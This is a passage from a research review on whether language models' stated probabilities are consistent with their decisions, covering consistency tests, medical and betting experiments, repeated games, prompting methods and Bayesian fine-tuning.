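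The researcher doesn't need to know the agent's values or C. The agent may strongly prefer not to miss an illness, for instance, or prefer to avoid treatment. But its preferences must be the same in every case, and the evidence must affect its choice only by changing its belief.

### The first condition: no leftover information

Let p be the reported belief and θ the truth. The first condition is

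Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p),

which means that once we know the report, the action carries no further information about the truth. This follows from the description of the agent. The evidence reaches the choice only through the belief, and any remaining randomness has nothing to do with the truth. Among patients with the same reported probability, the ill and the healthy should therefore receive treatment equally often.

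Suppose a model reports a 60% probability of illness for each of 1,000 patients, of whom 600 are ill. It treats 480 of the ill patients (80%) and 200 of the healthy ones (50%). Of the patients it treats, 71% are ill, compared with 38% of those it leaves untreated. Its decisions therefore separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones, although it reported the same probability for all of them. It had no access to the diagnoses, so it must have responded to something in the evidence that its reported probability did not reflect. A model that treated 68% of the ill patients and 68% of the healthy ones would pass the test.

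The reports don't have to be accurate. If only 300 of the 1,000 patients were ill, a report of 60% would be badly wrong, but the model would still pass if it treated the ill and the healthy at the same rate. The condition also allows agents to exaggerate small risks or dislike gambles, as long as these attitudes affect decisions only through the belief.

Passing this condition alone is weak evidence that an agent's reports guide its decisions. Yamin and colleagues describe an agent that reports a random number between 0 and 1 and then picks an action at random. It passes perfectly because its actions contain no information about the truth, whether or not one knows the report.

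### The second condition: choices move with the belief

The second condition concerns how choices change as the reported probability rises. Let d(a) be the value of action a when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy. For treatment this difference is presumably large, and for sending the patient home it is negative. The condition says that there must be some values of d, not all equal, for which

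m(p) = sum of π(a)d(a) over all actions a

never falls as p rises. With two actions, this means that the probability of one of them never falls. A model that treats 30% of patients when it reports 40%, 70% when it reports 60%, and 50% when it reports 80% fails, because no fixed preferences could make treatment more attractive and then less attractive as illness becomes more likely.

The proof is short. Take a belief p with choice probabilities π and expected values U, and a higher belief p′ with π′ and U′. At p the agent prefers π to π′, and at p′ it prefers π′ to π:

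sum of π(a)U(a) − C(π) ≥ sum of π′(a)U(a) − C(π′)

sum of π′(a)U′(a) − C(π′) ≥ sum of π(a)U′(a) − C(π)

Adding the two lines cancels C and leaves

sum of [π′(a) − π(a)][U′(a) − U(a)] ≥ 0.

Raising the belief from p to p′ changes the value of each action by (p′ − p)d(a). The last line therefore becomes (p′ − p)(m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0, so m cannot fall as the belief rises.

When the hidden fact has more than two possible values, beliefs no longer lie on a single line, and the condition covers loops of beliefs instead. For any sequence of M beliefs that returns to its starting point,

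sum over m = 1, …, M of the sum over a of πₘ(a)[Uₘ(a) − Uₘ₊₁(a)] ≥ 0.

Mathematicians call this cyclic monotonicity, and the proof again adds up the agent's preferences so that C cancels.

### What can still pass

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together are sufficient as well as necessary. If the data satisfy both, some nearly rational agent who held the reported beliefs would have produced exactly the same data. Satisfying both conditions does not, however, show that the report guides the decision.

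Even the random agent passes, because its choice probabilities are flat and m never falls. A rational agent who didn't care about the outcome would behave the same way. Researchers therefore also need to check how much the choices change. The revised version does this by finding the values of d that give m the largest consistent increase.

A model that halves every probability before reporting it also passes the test. The halved reports still separate the same patients and rank them in the same order, so both conditions still hold. The test can therefore detect when a report leaves out information, but not when a model misreports probabilities by a fixed rule.

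A model's choice of action may also influence the probability it reports. If a model first leans towards an action and then reports a probability that suits it, its reports and actions will match very closely. Kumaran (2026) raises this possibility in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Four models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right.

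Some failures are visible only if the researcher states a payoff. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 10/11, or 91%, sure. The models almost never abstained. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's choices agreed with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Yet a model that always answers satisfies both conditions above, since it may just value answering. A researcher can call this behavior a mistake only by assuming that the model accepted the stated payoffs as its own.

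### Diagnosing patients

Yamin and colleagues applied their tests to four medical tasks. Two used real data on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used models of fever and infant crying that a pediatrics expert built. They drew 200 cases for each task and repeated each case five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

To measure violations of the first condition, the researchers trained a program to predict a model's action from its reported probability, then checked how much the predictions improved when they also gave the program the truth. The table gives the improvement in the study's first version, as a percentage reduction in a standard measure of prediction error. A model that satisfied the condition would score about zero.

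| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

Twelve of the 16 improvements are clearly above zero, though most are modest. On every task, GPT-5 had smaller violations with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than a comparison of different models would be.

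A second measure directly estimated how much information the action and the truth share once the report is known. By this measure, all 16 combinations violate the condition, but the two measures sometimes give very different results. Llama 4 Scout on the crying task has the largest violation by the second measure and one of the smallest by the first. Estimates of shared information can be above zero by chance, and 1,000 answers about 200 cases are less informative than answers about 1,000 separate cases. Shuffling the true outcomes among the cases and repeating the calculation would show how much of each estimate is noise.

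Correcting the reports for overconfidence or underconfidence raised the estimated violation in 15 of the 16 combinations. This is unsurprising, since such a correction can merge different reports but cannot separate patients who had the same report.

To test whether the models had different preferences for different patients, Yamin and colleagues also gave the prediction program the patient's details. Adding the truth still improved its predictions in 12 of 16 combinations, though usually by less than before, and the researchers conclude that context doesn't fully explain the violations. But the models never saw the truth, so any information about it in their actions must come from the evidence in the prompt. If a perfect predictor had all of that evidence, adding the truth wouldn't improve its predictions. The remaining improvement probably means that the program had not learned everything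 it could from the patient's details.

The second condition held better. When the choice was between diagnosing a medical condition and ruling it out, only Llama 4 Scout's choices on diabetes moved significantly in the wrong direction, and they did so in half of the comparisons between lower and higher reported probabilities. Violations involving deferral occurred in eight of the 16 combinations. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no violations of either kind.

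Some of the violations involving deferral may be reasonable. A doctor may estimate a 30% risk for each of two patients but defer only on the one with a nearly empty medical record, because more tests would help. The framework counts this as a violation because it allows only the probability to affect the decision. The first version also compared two actions at a time, which assumes that the third action doesn't affect their relative odds. The revised condition, which uses m, drops that assumption.

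The researchers also told the models which scoring rule would grade them. One rule was the absolute error, which, like the linear rule, rewards exaggerated reports. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 didn't exploit this. Their reports changed by 6 to 11 percentage points, about as much as they varied when the researchers repeated the same question. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed by about 22 points, but they changed as much under a rule that rewards honesty.

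Finally, the researchers checked whether a model's probability of illness before a test matched the weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result, as Bayes' rule requires. All the models usually deviated from this rule more than a statistical predictor trained on the data did, and the models whose decisions best matched their reports did not consistently follow the rule more closely than the others.

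### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a model's belief as a hidden number that shows up imperfectly in many answers, whereas the tests above use a single report as the belief. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

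Three of the questions asked how likely the fact was, in numbers or words. The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of these put the same trade-off in different forms. For example, a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if

4p − (1 − p) ≥ 0,

or p ≥ 20%. A model should make the same choice if told to act whenever the probability is at least 20%, or if told that missing a case costs four times as much as a false alarm.

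Smolin and Wilder assumed that a higher hidden belief always makes a positive decision more likely. They estimated the belief from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group's answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

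Stated probabilities were fairly good measures of this belief in capable models. In the best ones, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a considerably worse summary in weak models.

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models examined in detail, also began to act at a probability close to the threshold given in the prompt. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. They may still have a belief, because the same internal estimate can guide both choices with a different threshold for each. But taking their probabilities literally would give wrong predictions of their choices.

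In the capable models, the decisions also contained little information about the truth beyond the estimated belief, with average violations below 5% on the study's scale. This test is easier than the one for reported probabilities because the researchers estimated the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

Smolin and Wilder told every model to reason before it answered. Their results look better than those for the matrix games of Sobotka and colleagues, where the models that had to answer immediately did worst.

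However, reasoning makes a model's beliefs harder to measure. In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote several separate lines of reasoning about each case and gave several probabilities after each line. Typically, about half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A model that reports a probability in one run and decides in another may therefore hold somewhat different beliefs in the two runs.

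Such variation can violate the first condition even if the model is honest and sensible in both runs. Two patients might each get a report of 60%, even though repeated questions would give an average of 70% for one and 50% for the other. The model will treat the first patient more often, and that patient is also more likely to be ill if the model's average reports are at all informative about illness. The decision then seems to contain information that the report left out, but the discrepancy comes from noise in a single report. Averaging several reports before testing would reduce the problem.

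### Betting against a forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to forecast 366 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100 in play money and a market price, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model should back "yes" if its probability for the event is higher than the price implies, and "no" if it is lower.

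No model bet on the side its forecast favored in more than 79% of cases in any version of the test, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. Most of the models could do the task in principle, since all except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin.

Looking only at which side a model bets on avoids strong assumptions about payoffs, because a cautious player may bet less but has no reason to back the side that looks overpriced. Trusting the market would not explain the result either. A model that forecasts 70% and sees a price of 50% might revise its estimate to 60%, but "yes" would still be the better bet. Random variation does not fully explain the result, since the models chose the same side about 90% of the time under two different betting goals.

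However, one of the two measures of belief is questionable. It treated the probability of the token "T" as the model's belief when the model had to say whether an event would happen. A model that puts the chance at 40% might answer "F" almost every time, and this method would record a belief near zero. If the market price were 20%, betting on "yes" would be sensible but would count as inconsistent. The researchers also asked for forecasts in words and found inconsistent bets with those too, so this flaw can't explain all of the inconsistency.

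An earlier version, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, also tested updating by having models estimate patients' risk of diabetes before and after receiving more information. The new estimates differed from those that Bayes' rule required by an average squared difference of 0.06 to 0.25, or typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points. The new estimates were often less accurate than the old ones. This test also used token probabilities, which may exaggerate the gaps.

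In two further experiments, Pal and colleagues took an approach closer to the second condition. In one, they let models search for an answer if they were unsure. In the other, they told models that their answer was wrong. They checked only whether a model searched or gave in more often when its confidence was lower, without specifying how low its confidence should be before it did so. Models usually did, but the relationship was moderate. GPT-4o, which did badly at betting, was among the best at defending the answers it was confident in. Well-calibrated models were barely more consistent than others on average, though seven models are too few to measure this precisely.

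### Applying the tests to games

The framework applies to a one-shot game with simultaneous moves if the payoffs stay the same across rounds. The hidden fact is the opponent's action. In all the rounds where a seeker reports a 60% chance that the hider will choose action 1, the seeker's own choice should be unrelated to what the hider does. If payoffs vary, as they did in the matrix games, researchers have to compare rounds with the same payoffs, because the best action for a given belief can change with the payoffs.

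The test is harder to interpret when the opponent can predict the player. Suppose a seeker reports 50% in every round and alternates between the two actions out of habit. A hider who notices the pattern will always choose the action that the seeker won't. The seeker's choice then predicts the hider's action perfectly, and the first condition fails. It fails because the hider has learned the seeker's pattern, although such a failure would usually be taken to mean that the seeker knows more than it reports. Payoffs help distinguish the two explanations, since a seeker with hidden knowledge should win more often and this one loses every round.

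Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models on recorded histories, as *Beyond Successful Play* did with GPT-5.4, and drawing the opponent's next action from a known probability, regardless of the model's move. This would remove some of the interaction that makes the game interesting.

If the opponent sees the player's move before responding, a single probability is not enough, because the response can depend on the move. In the ultimatum game, for example, a generous offer makes acceptance more likely. The researcher therefore needs the proposer's probability of acceptance for every possible offer, and has to apply both conditions to the whole list of probabilities.

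In a repeated game, a player's forecast of the next move may not reveal the belief that matters for its choice. Suppose the opponent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its 70% chance of continuing, either always cooperates or plays tit for tat. Both types begin by cooperating, so a player who knows this should be certain of cooperation in round one, whatever it believes about the type. But if its only choices are to cooperate throughout or defect throughout, it does better by defecting when the probability that the opponent always cooperates is above 2/7, or about 29%. A test of whether beliefs guide this choice must therefore ask about the opponent's type.

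The value of each action also changes during the game. Against an opponent who never forgives a defection, cooperating is worth much less after the first defection. The framework requires fixed values, so researchers should compare only decisions made after equivalent histories, which leaves fewer cases for each comparison. They also need to know whether the player plans for later rounds.

Smolin and Wilder's closest test to such a game is the Werewolf test, which avoids most of these difficulties. The models read transcripts of games that others had played, then said how they would vote if it were the final vote, so no other player could react to their answers.

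## What does prompting change?

To choose well in a repeated game, a model has to read the history, predict the opponent's next move and work out the best response. Researchers have written prompts for each of these steps. In the simplest, they ask the model to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. In others, they ask it to work through a chain of beliefs and best responses, or to think about the other player's goals and intentions. Some also add software that stores the model's guesses about an opponent and tests them every round.

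All of these have raised payoffs in some games, but it is harder to show that they improve the model's beliefs.

### Predicting first, then choosing

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues introduced prediction-first prompting under the name Social Chain-of-Thought. They developed it for GPT-4, a 2023 model, in a game called the Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose football or ballet and earn nothing unless their choices match. If they match, one player gets 10 points for football and 7 for ballet, and the other gets the reverse. People often solve this by taking turns getting their preferred option.

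GPT-4 played ten rounds as the player who prefers football, with a program that alternated between football and ballet. It chose football every time, so the players matched in only five rounds. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it only watched the game. GPT-4 could therefore predict ballet and still choose football, which earned it nothing in those rounds.

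When GPT-4 had to predict before choosing, it began to alternate from round 5 and matched its partner in eight rounds. This gives it 71 points, compared with 50 for always choosing football. This partner never gave in, though holding out for football can be sensible against a partner that might.

The prompt also told GPT-4 to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes, so some of the improvement may come from the chance to reason, which the ordinary prompt did not give it.

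Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma with GPT-4. In the Battle of the Sexes, people who played with the prediction-first version matched its choice more often and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't change significantly. A forecast is less useful there because defection is the dominant action in any single round.

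Information about the opponent can also change play. GPT-4 normally stopped cooperating for good after a single defection, but it forgave the other player when told that players sometimes make mistakes. When told that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round. That earns the most points against such a player, so a more accurate belief made GPT-4 less cooperative.

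### Higher payoffs without accurate predictions

Sohail and colleagues used the same technique in their inspection game, in which an employee decides whether to work while an employer program decides whether to inspect. Payoffs rose for all three models they prompted this way. (They did not prompt GPT-5 to predict first, because it already reasons before it answers.)

| Model | Payoff, ordinary prompt | Payoff, prediction first | Predictions of the employer |
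|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% of maximum | 56% | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 50% | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28% | 45% | Worse than chance |

The last two columns are closely connected, because an employee who always best responds to its own prediction succeeds exactly as often as the prediction is right. With the new prompt, the payoffs are a little above half, half, and a little below half, which fits this well.

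A coin toss earns 50%, so only GPT-4.1 did better than it could have done with no beliefs. The large gains came mostly because DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 stopped shirking almost all the time. With the new prompt, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds, respectively, which made them much harder to exploit. Of the 19 percentage points GPT-4.1 gained, about 13 only brought it up to 50%.

A useful comparison would be to tell the models to choose at random, or to have software toss a coin for them. If payoffs rose as much as they did when the models made predictions, the predictions would have helped only by making the models' choices more varied.

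A model may know something about its opponent even if its predictions are no better than chance. This employer tries to outguess the employee, so a reasonable forecast can be wrong. Comparing each forecast with the employer's actual probability of inspecting would be a fairer test than counting correct guesses.

Sohail and colleagues also found that the prompt changed which formula best described the models' choices. With the prompt, GPT-4.1's and Gemini's choices best fit a formula for players with second-order beliefs, and DeepSeek's best fit one for a player who forecasts from the employer's past moves. They interpret this as more sophisticated reasoning, but a prompt that makes a model write a forecast and then act on it will naturally produce choices that fit a forecasting formula. Gemini's forecasts were worse than a coin toss even though its choices fit the most sophisticated formula.

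It's also unclear whether the models made their own choice after predicting. In one description of the experiment they did, but in another the prediction determined the corresponding rational choice, in which case the models may never have had to work out a best response.

In rock-paper-scissors, the prompt did not significantly change DeepSeek's overall payoff. Its score still fell as opponents became more sophisticated, but by 0.12 points per level instead of 0.23. With the same average and a gentler decline, DeepSeek must have scored roughly 0.12 points per round lower against the simplest opponent and roughly 0.12 higher against the most sophisticated one.

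The new prompt changed which formula best fit DeepSeek's choices, in the opposite direction from the inspection game. The best fit went from a player who estimates the opponent's level of reasoning and adjusts to it, under the ordinary prompt, to one who forecasts from past moves and never adjusts. Asking only for the next move may have encouraged DeepSeek to count moves and ignore how the opponent was choosing them.

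### Writing out every step

*Beyond Successful Play* tested a longer chain of steps in its hide-and-seek game. The model had to name the opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next action, state the best action for its own role, and then choose an action. Turning one loss into a win raises the score of a 50-round match by 2 points.

This format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points per match, or about four or five extra wins, against the most sophisticated of the main opponents. As seeker, GPT-5.4 gained 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Its built-in reasoning was off in these matches, so the format gave it its only chance to write before choosing. A prompt that just told it to think first might have worked equally well.

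The same format lowered the score of Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent. That means it lost about 13 and 16 more rounds per match, respectively. A seeker can beat this opponent just by alternating, so the longer format may have led the model to replace a simple, effective habit with an explicit theory that didn't work.

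The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the open models' results came from separate runs, which sometimes differed in their prompts and token limits. One version of the hider's prompt also asked for the opponent's next "hiding action", although the opponent was the seeker. This mistake can't explain Qwen2.5-32B's loss as seeker.

The effect also varied within the Qwen2.5 family. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse as seeker against all six opponents. The change for the 14-billion-parameter model as hider ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 21.7, depending on the opponent.

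A model can fill in every step without connecting them. In 2,000 decisions by Qwen2.5-7B, the final choice always matched the action the model had just called best. But that action was a best response to the model's own prediction only 39% of the time when it played seeker, compared with 96% when it played hider. It therefore tended to name the opposite of the predicted action in both roles, as if it had not fully taken its role into account.

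GPT-5.4 did not have this problem when it could reason and worked from recorded histories. In a small test, its choice was a best response to its own forecast in all 54 rounds, whether it gave the forecast directly, wrote a free summary first, or wrote out a chain of beliefs. The chain had the lowest average squared forecast error, 0.041 compared with 0.050 for the direct forecast. But in the larger test, with 24 matches, reporting beliefs did not reliably help. Asking for a further level, a belief about a belief about a belief, was tested in only six matches, with mixed results.

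GPT-5.4's weak point was its forecast. Qwen2.5-7B also did not reliably choose the best action given its forecast. Asking for a prediction can help a model that has a good forecast but isn't using it, as was apparently the case for GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. It is much less useful for a model whose forecast is wrong.

### Thinking about the other player's mind

A prompt can tell the model to consider the other player's mental state instead of asking for a prediction. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Yadav, Lan and colleagues tested such prompts in the ultimatum game. In their version, the players had $10 to split, and if an offer was rejected, the proposer could make another, for up to five rounds. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

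The researchers ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. The paper calls these instructions "prosocial beliefs", but they describe what a player should want, not what it should expect of the other player. Each player then answered directly, thought step by step, or reasoned about its own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both.

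The main measure was how far a player's offers and acceptances were from those expected of people with the same attitude. For example, a greedy proposer should keep at least $7 and a fair one $5. The table compares each prompt with step-by-step thinking. A negative number means that players came closer to the expected split.

| Prompt | First offers | Accepted offers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −14 cents | +26 cents |
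| Own mind | −12 cents | −17 cents (not significant) |
| Other player's mind | −16 cents | −3 cents (not significant) |
| Both | −14 cents | −25 cents |

Proposers who thought about the other player's mind did only 2 cents out of $10 better than those who answered directly. Yadav and colleagues conclude that thinking about the other player's mind is best for proposers, but it would be more accurate to say that step-by-step thinking made first offers slightly worse. The evidence that thinking about minds helps is stronger for responders, who accepted more suitable offers when they thought about both minds than when they answered directly.

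Most of the effects of the reasoning prompts disappeared when the researchers used a statistical model that accounts for similarities between related games, but the effects of the greedy, fair and selfless instructions largely remained.

Greedy proposers described their opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games, yet on average they got only 60% to 64% of the money. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative prevents them from acting fully selfishly. But a greedy proposer who expects low offers to fail would also ask for less. The researchers did not ask proposers how likely each offer was to succeed, so they can't tell these explanations apart, a difficulty Manski pointed out.

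A smaller test with newer models suggests that the proposer's share depends on the responder. As a proposer instructed to be greedy, Claude Opus 4.8 had a share of 89% to 90% with a selfless responder, but 50% with a fair or greedy one. It could not see the responder's private reasoning. If these are the final splits, Claude may have been willing to act greedily and conceded only when the responder resisted.

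(The October 2026 version of the paper also withdraws an earlier finding that greedy proposers behaved more like greedy people when they abandoned greedy strategies. The original analysis had compared their offers with combinations of instruction and strategy that never occurred in the games.)

### Adding software that tests hypotheses

A prompt leaves the model to keep track of its own ideas about the opponent. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, gave part of that job to software. Their system, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, asks GPT-4o to suggest possible strategies for the opponent, such as countering the agent's previous move. In each round, GPT-4o uses the three best hypotheses to predict the next move, and the software then updates their scores:

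new score = old score + 0.3 × (result − old score)

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent trusts a hypothesis once its score reaches 0.7. If the score starts at zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which bring it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. If no hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses the newest one.

These scores are not probabilities, and they behave very differently from Bayesian beliefs. One wrong prediction lowers even a perfect score from 1 to 0.4, so the agent stops trusting the hypothesis. This is useful if the opponent has just changed its strategy, but an overreaction if the opponent follows a rule 90% of the time. A Bayesian who allowed for such lapses would barely lose confidence in a rule that had worked 15 times in a row and then failed once.

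After each round, the system also calculates the agent's regret, which is the difference between what the agent earned and the most it could have earned against the opponent's actual move. It then weighs this regret against each strategy's expected payoff.

Liu and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler ones, each averaged over five runs. The Hypothetical Mind proposes and tests hypotheses but does not review its moves, Reflexion reviews its moves but keeps no hypotheses, and plain GPT-4o receives only the history. These comparisons serve as ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time. But Reflexion and the Hypothetical Mind are separate designs, so they may differ from the full system in other ways.

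In rock-paper-scissors, the full system generally earned the most. The Hypothetical Mind did about as well against opponents that always made the same move, so testing hypotheses was enough against them. The full system's lead was larger in Colonel Blotto, where players divide their troops among three battlefields, and grew with the number of troops. The full system also did best against most opponents in the Battle of the Sexes.

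In the prisoner's dilemma, the full system earned the most against tit for tat and two other fixed strategies, but plain GPT-4o did better against the grim opponent and two opponents played by language models. The extra software can therefore be a disadvantage when the model already plays well.

Liu and colleagues say that reviewing past moves helped the agent escape repeated mutual defection when it played against tit for tat. Their definition of regret can't explain this on its own. Defection is dominant in any single round, so defecting never causes regret, while cooperating always does. Later rounds must have affected the agent's choices in some other way, perhaps through GPT-4o's written reflections.

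They also prove that the agent will eventually play a best response if the opponent's strategy never changes and the correct hypothesis is on the agent's list. The second assumption is strong, because software can't test a hypothesis that the model never proposes. A similar rock-paper-scissors agent, built by Cross and colleagues, often failed to propose the right hypothesis. Liu and colleagues report rewards but not how often the hypotheses predicted correctly, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better beliefs.

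A more recent system, *SAGE* (2026), uses software to briefly summarize the opponent's behavior over the past few games for the model, and also gives it an equilibrium strategy as a reference. In such a system, part of the belief is outside the model, so if a researcher asks the model what it expects, the answer may only repeat the summary.

### Does a prompt reveal a belief or create one?

When GPT-4 predicts ballet and then chooses it, it may have expected ballet all along, with the question only making it use that expectation. Or it may have had no expectation until the question made it form one. Its answers and moves would be the same in both cases.

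There is some evidence for each explanation. When Sobotka and colleagues asked models only for a move, their probes could still recover much of what the models would have said about the opponent. This suggests that a question can reveal information that is already there. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, by contrast, a model whose opponent always cooperated gave the right answer almost no probability until it had reasoned.

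The researchers interpret this as the model starting with no opinion and gradually forming one. But when the opponent always defected, the same model strongly favored the right answer even before reasoning. It may have started with a default guess that happened to be right in that case. The study measured stated beliefs, so information about the other opponents may also have already been in the activations.

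Both explanations can be partly true. A model's activations might contain a count of the opponent's past moves, which the model turns into a forecast only when prompted to.

An experiment to separate them would need an open model and a fixed set of game histories. Researchers would first ask the model only for a move and record its activations. In separate runs, they would ask it for an immediate forecast, and train a probe to predict that forecast from the recorded activations. The most informative cases are wrong forecasts. Information about the true answer would not be enough to predict the model's mistakes, so a probe that succeeds there has probably found something close to the model's own expectation. A second predictor, trained only on the written history, would show whether the mistakes follow a simple pattern that the probe could have learned without finding a forecast.

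The researchers would also need to separate the effect of predicting what the other player will do from the effect of reasoning before answering. The three prompts in *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), which studies a coordination game where players choose words, are a good example to follow. The first asks only for a choice, the second adds an instruction to think step by step, and the third tells the model to think step by step about what the other player will do, given what each knows about the other. Only an improvement from the second prompt to the third would be evidence that thinking about the other player helps.

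Finally, the researchers could let the model write its prediction, replace it with the opposite one, and then ask for a move. If the move changes to suit the new prediction, the model is acting on the written text. If it doesn't, the model may be using an expectation it formed earlier, or it may be ignoring predictions. Repeating the test on histories where the probe detects a strong internal forecast and on histories where it detects none would help distinguish these two explanations.

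## What does fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on examples of a particular task, whereas prompting leaves them unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that the researcher supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

### What to train on

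The simplest fine-tuning target is the right action in each round. A model can learn this as a habit, without any belief about its opponent. For example, a seeker that trains against a win-stay, lose-shift hider only needs to learn to alternate.

Researchers can instead train the model to state the probability of the opponent's next action. The model may then learn a rule of thumb, such as reporting the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose that action. This rule fails against an opponent that reacts to what it expects the player to do.

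A third option is to train the model to copy the predictions of a program that updates by Bayes' rule. The training data includes only the program's predictions, so the model can learn any shortcut that usually produces the same ones.

Reward from play is the least specific fine-tuning target. A model trained on it may win more often because it has better beliefs about its opponent, because it has become harder to predict, or because it has found a weakness in one particular opponent.

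### Bayesian teaching

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained models to copy a Bayesian program that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user chose.

The users are simulated. Each has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for every feature, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. This gives 5⁴ = 625 possible users, or 624 without the one whose weights are all 0.

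The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every set that would have led to a different choice. It then averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores highest on that average. Its recommendations are right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

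Qiu and colleagues trained three open models on 6,240 conversations between users and the Bayesian Assistant. For comparison, they trained other copies on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. The table gives accuracy on unseen flights after five rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Assistant's predictions |
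|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Without extra training, the three models hardly improved after the first round. After Bayesian teaching, their recommendations agreed with the Assistant's about 80% of the time.

Training on the Assistant's predictions, which are often wrong, works better than training on correct answers, probably because the correct answer depends on preferences the model cannot yet know. Suppose the evidence so far gives flight 1 a 50% chance of being the user's choice and the other two flights 25% each. Flight 1 would then be the correct answer in only half of such cases, while the Assistant would normally recommend it every time. The Assistant's predictions are therefore a less noisy guide to what the evidence supports.

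Random mistakes don't have this effect. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%. The Assistant's prior mattered less. Gemma still reached 66% when the Assistant started with a prior about travelers opposed to Gemma's own.

The training also helped with tasks the models had not been trained on. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% in recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in a shopping task with real products. Training on correct answers for flights gave 53% on hotels and 61% on shopping, while training directly on the shopping task gave 84% on that task.

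The trained Gemma even beat its teacher, the Assistant, when simulated users sometimes chose a flight they did not prefer. The Assistant permanently rules out a user's true preferences after one choice that conflicts with them, while the model apparently gives such a choice less weight.

These users have fixed preferences, gain nothing by misleading the assistant, and choose the same flight whatever it recommends, so inferring their preferences differs from playing against an opponent who adapts. The task is closer to the matrix games in which Sobotka and colleagues asked models to identify a fixed opponent type.

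### Better recommendations and better beliefs

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, and used those ratings to calculate which flight to recommend. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of these calculated recommendations from 48% to 72% for Gemma and from 47% to 72% for Llama. Qwen's own recommendations improved by 31 percentage points, but those calculated from its ratings improved only from 34% to 36%, so Qwen had learned to choose much better without learning to report the basis for its choices.

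The reverse also happened when the researchers trained Gemma only to state the Assistant's best estimate of the preferences. Its stated beliefs supported 79% accuracy, but its own recommendations were only 55% accurate. Training on both targets brought the two figures to 79% and 78%. A model can therefore learn to report a belief without learning to act well, or the other way round.

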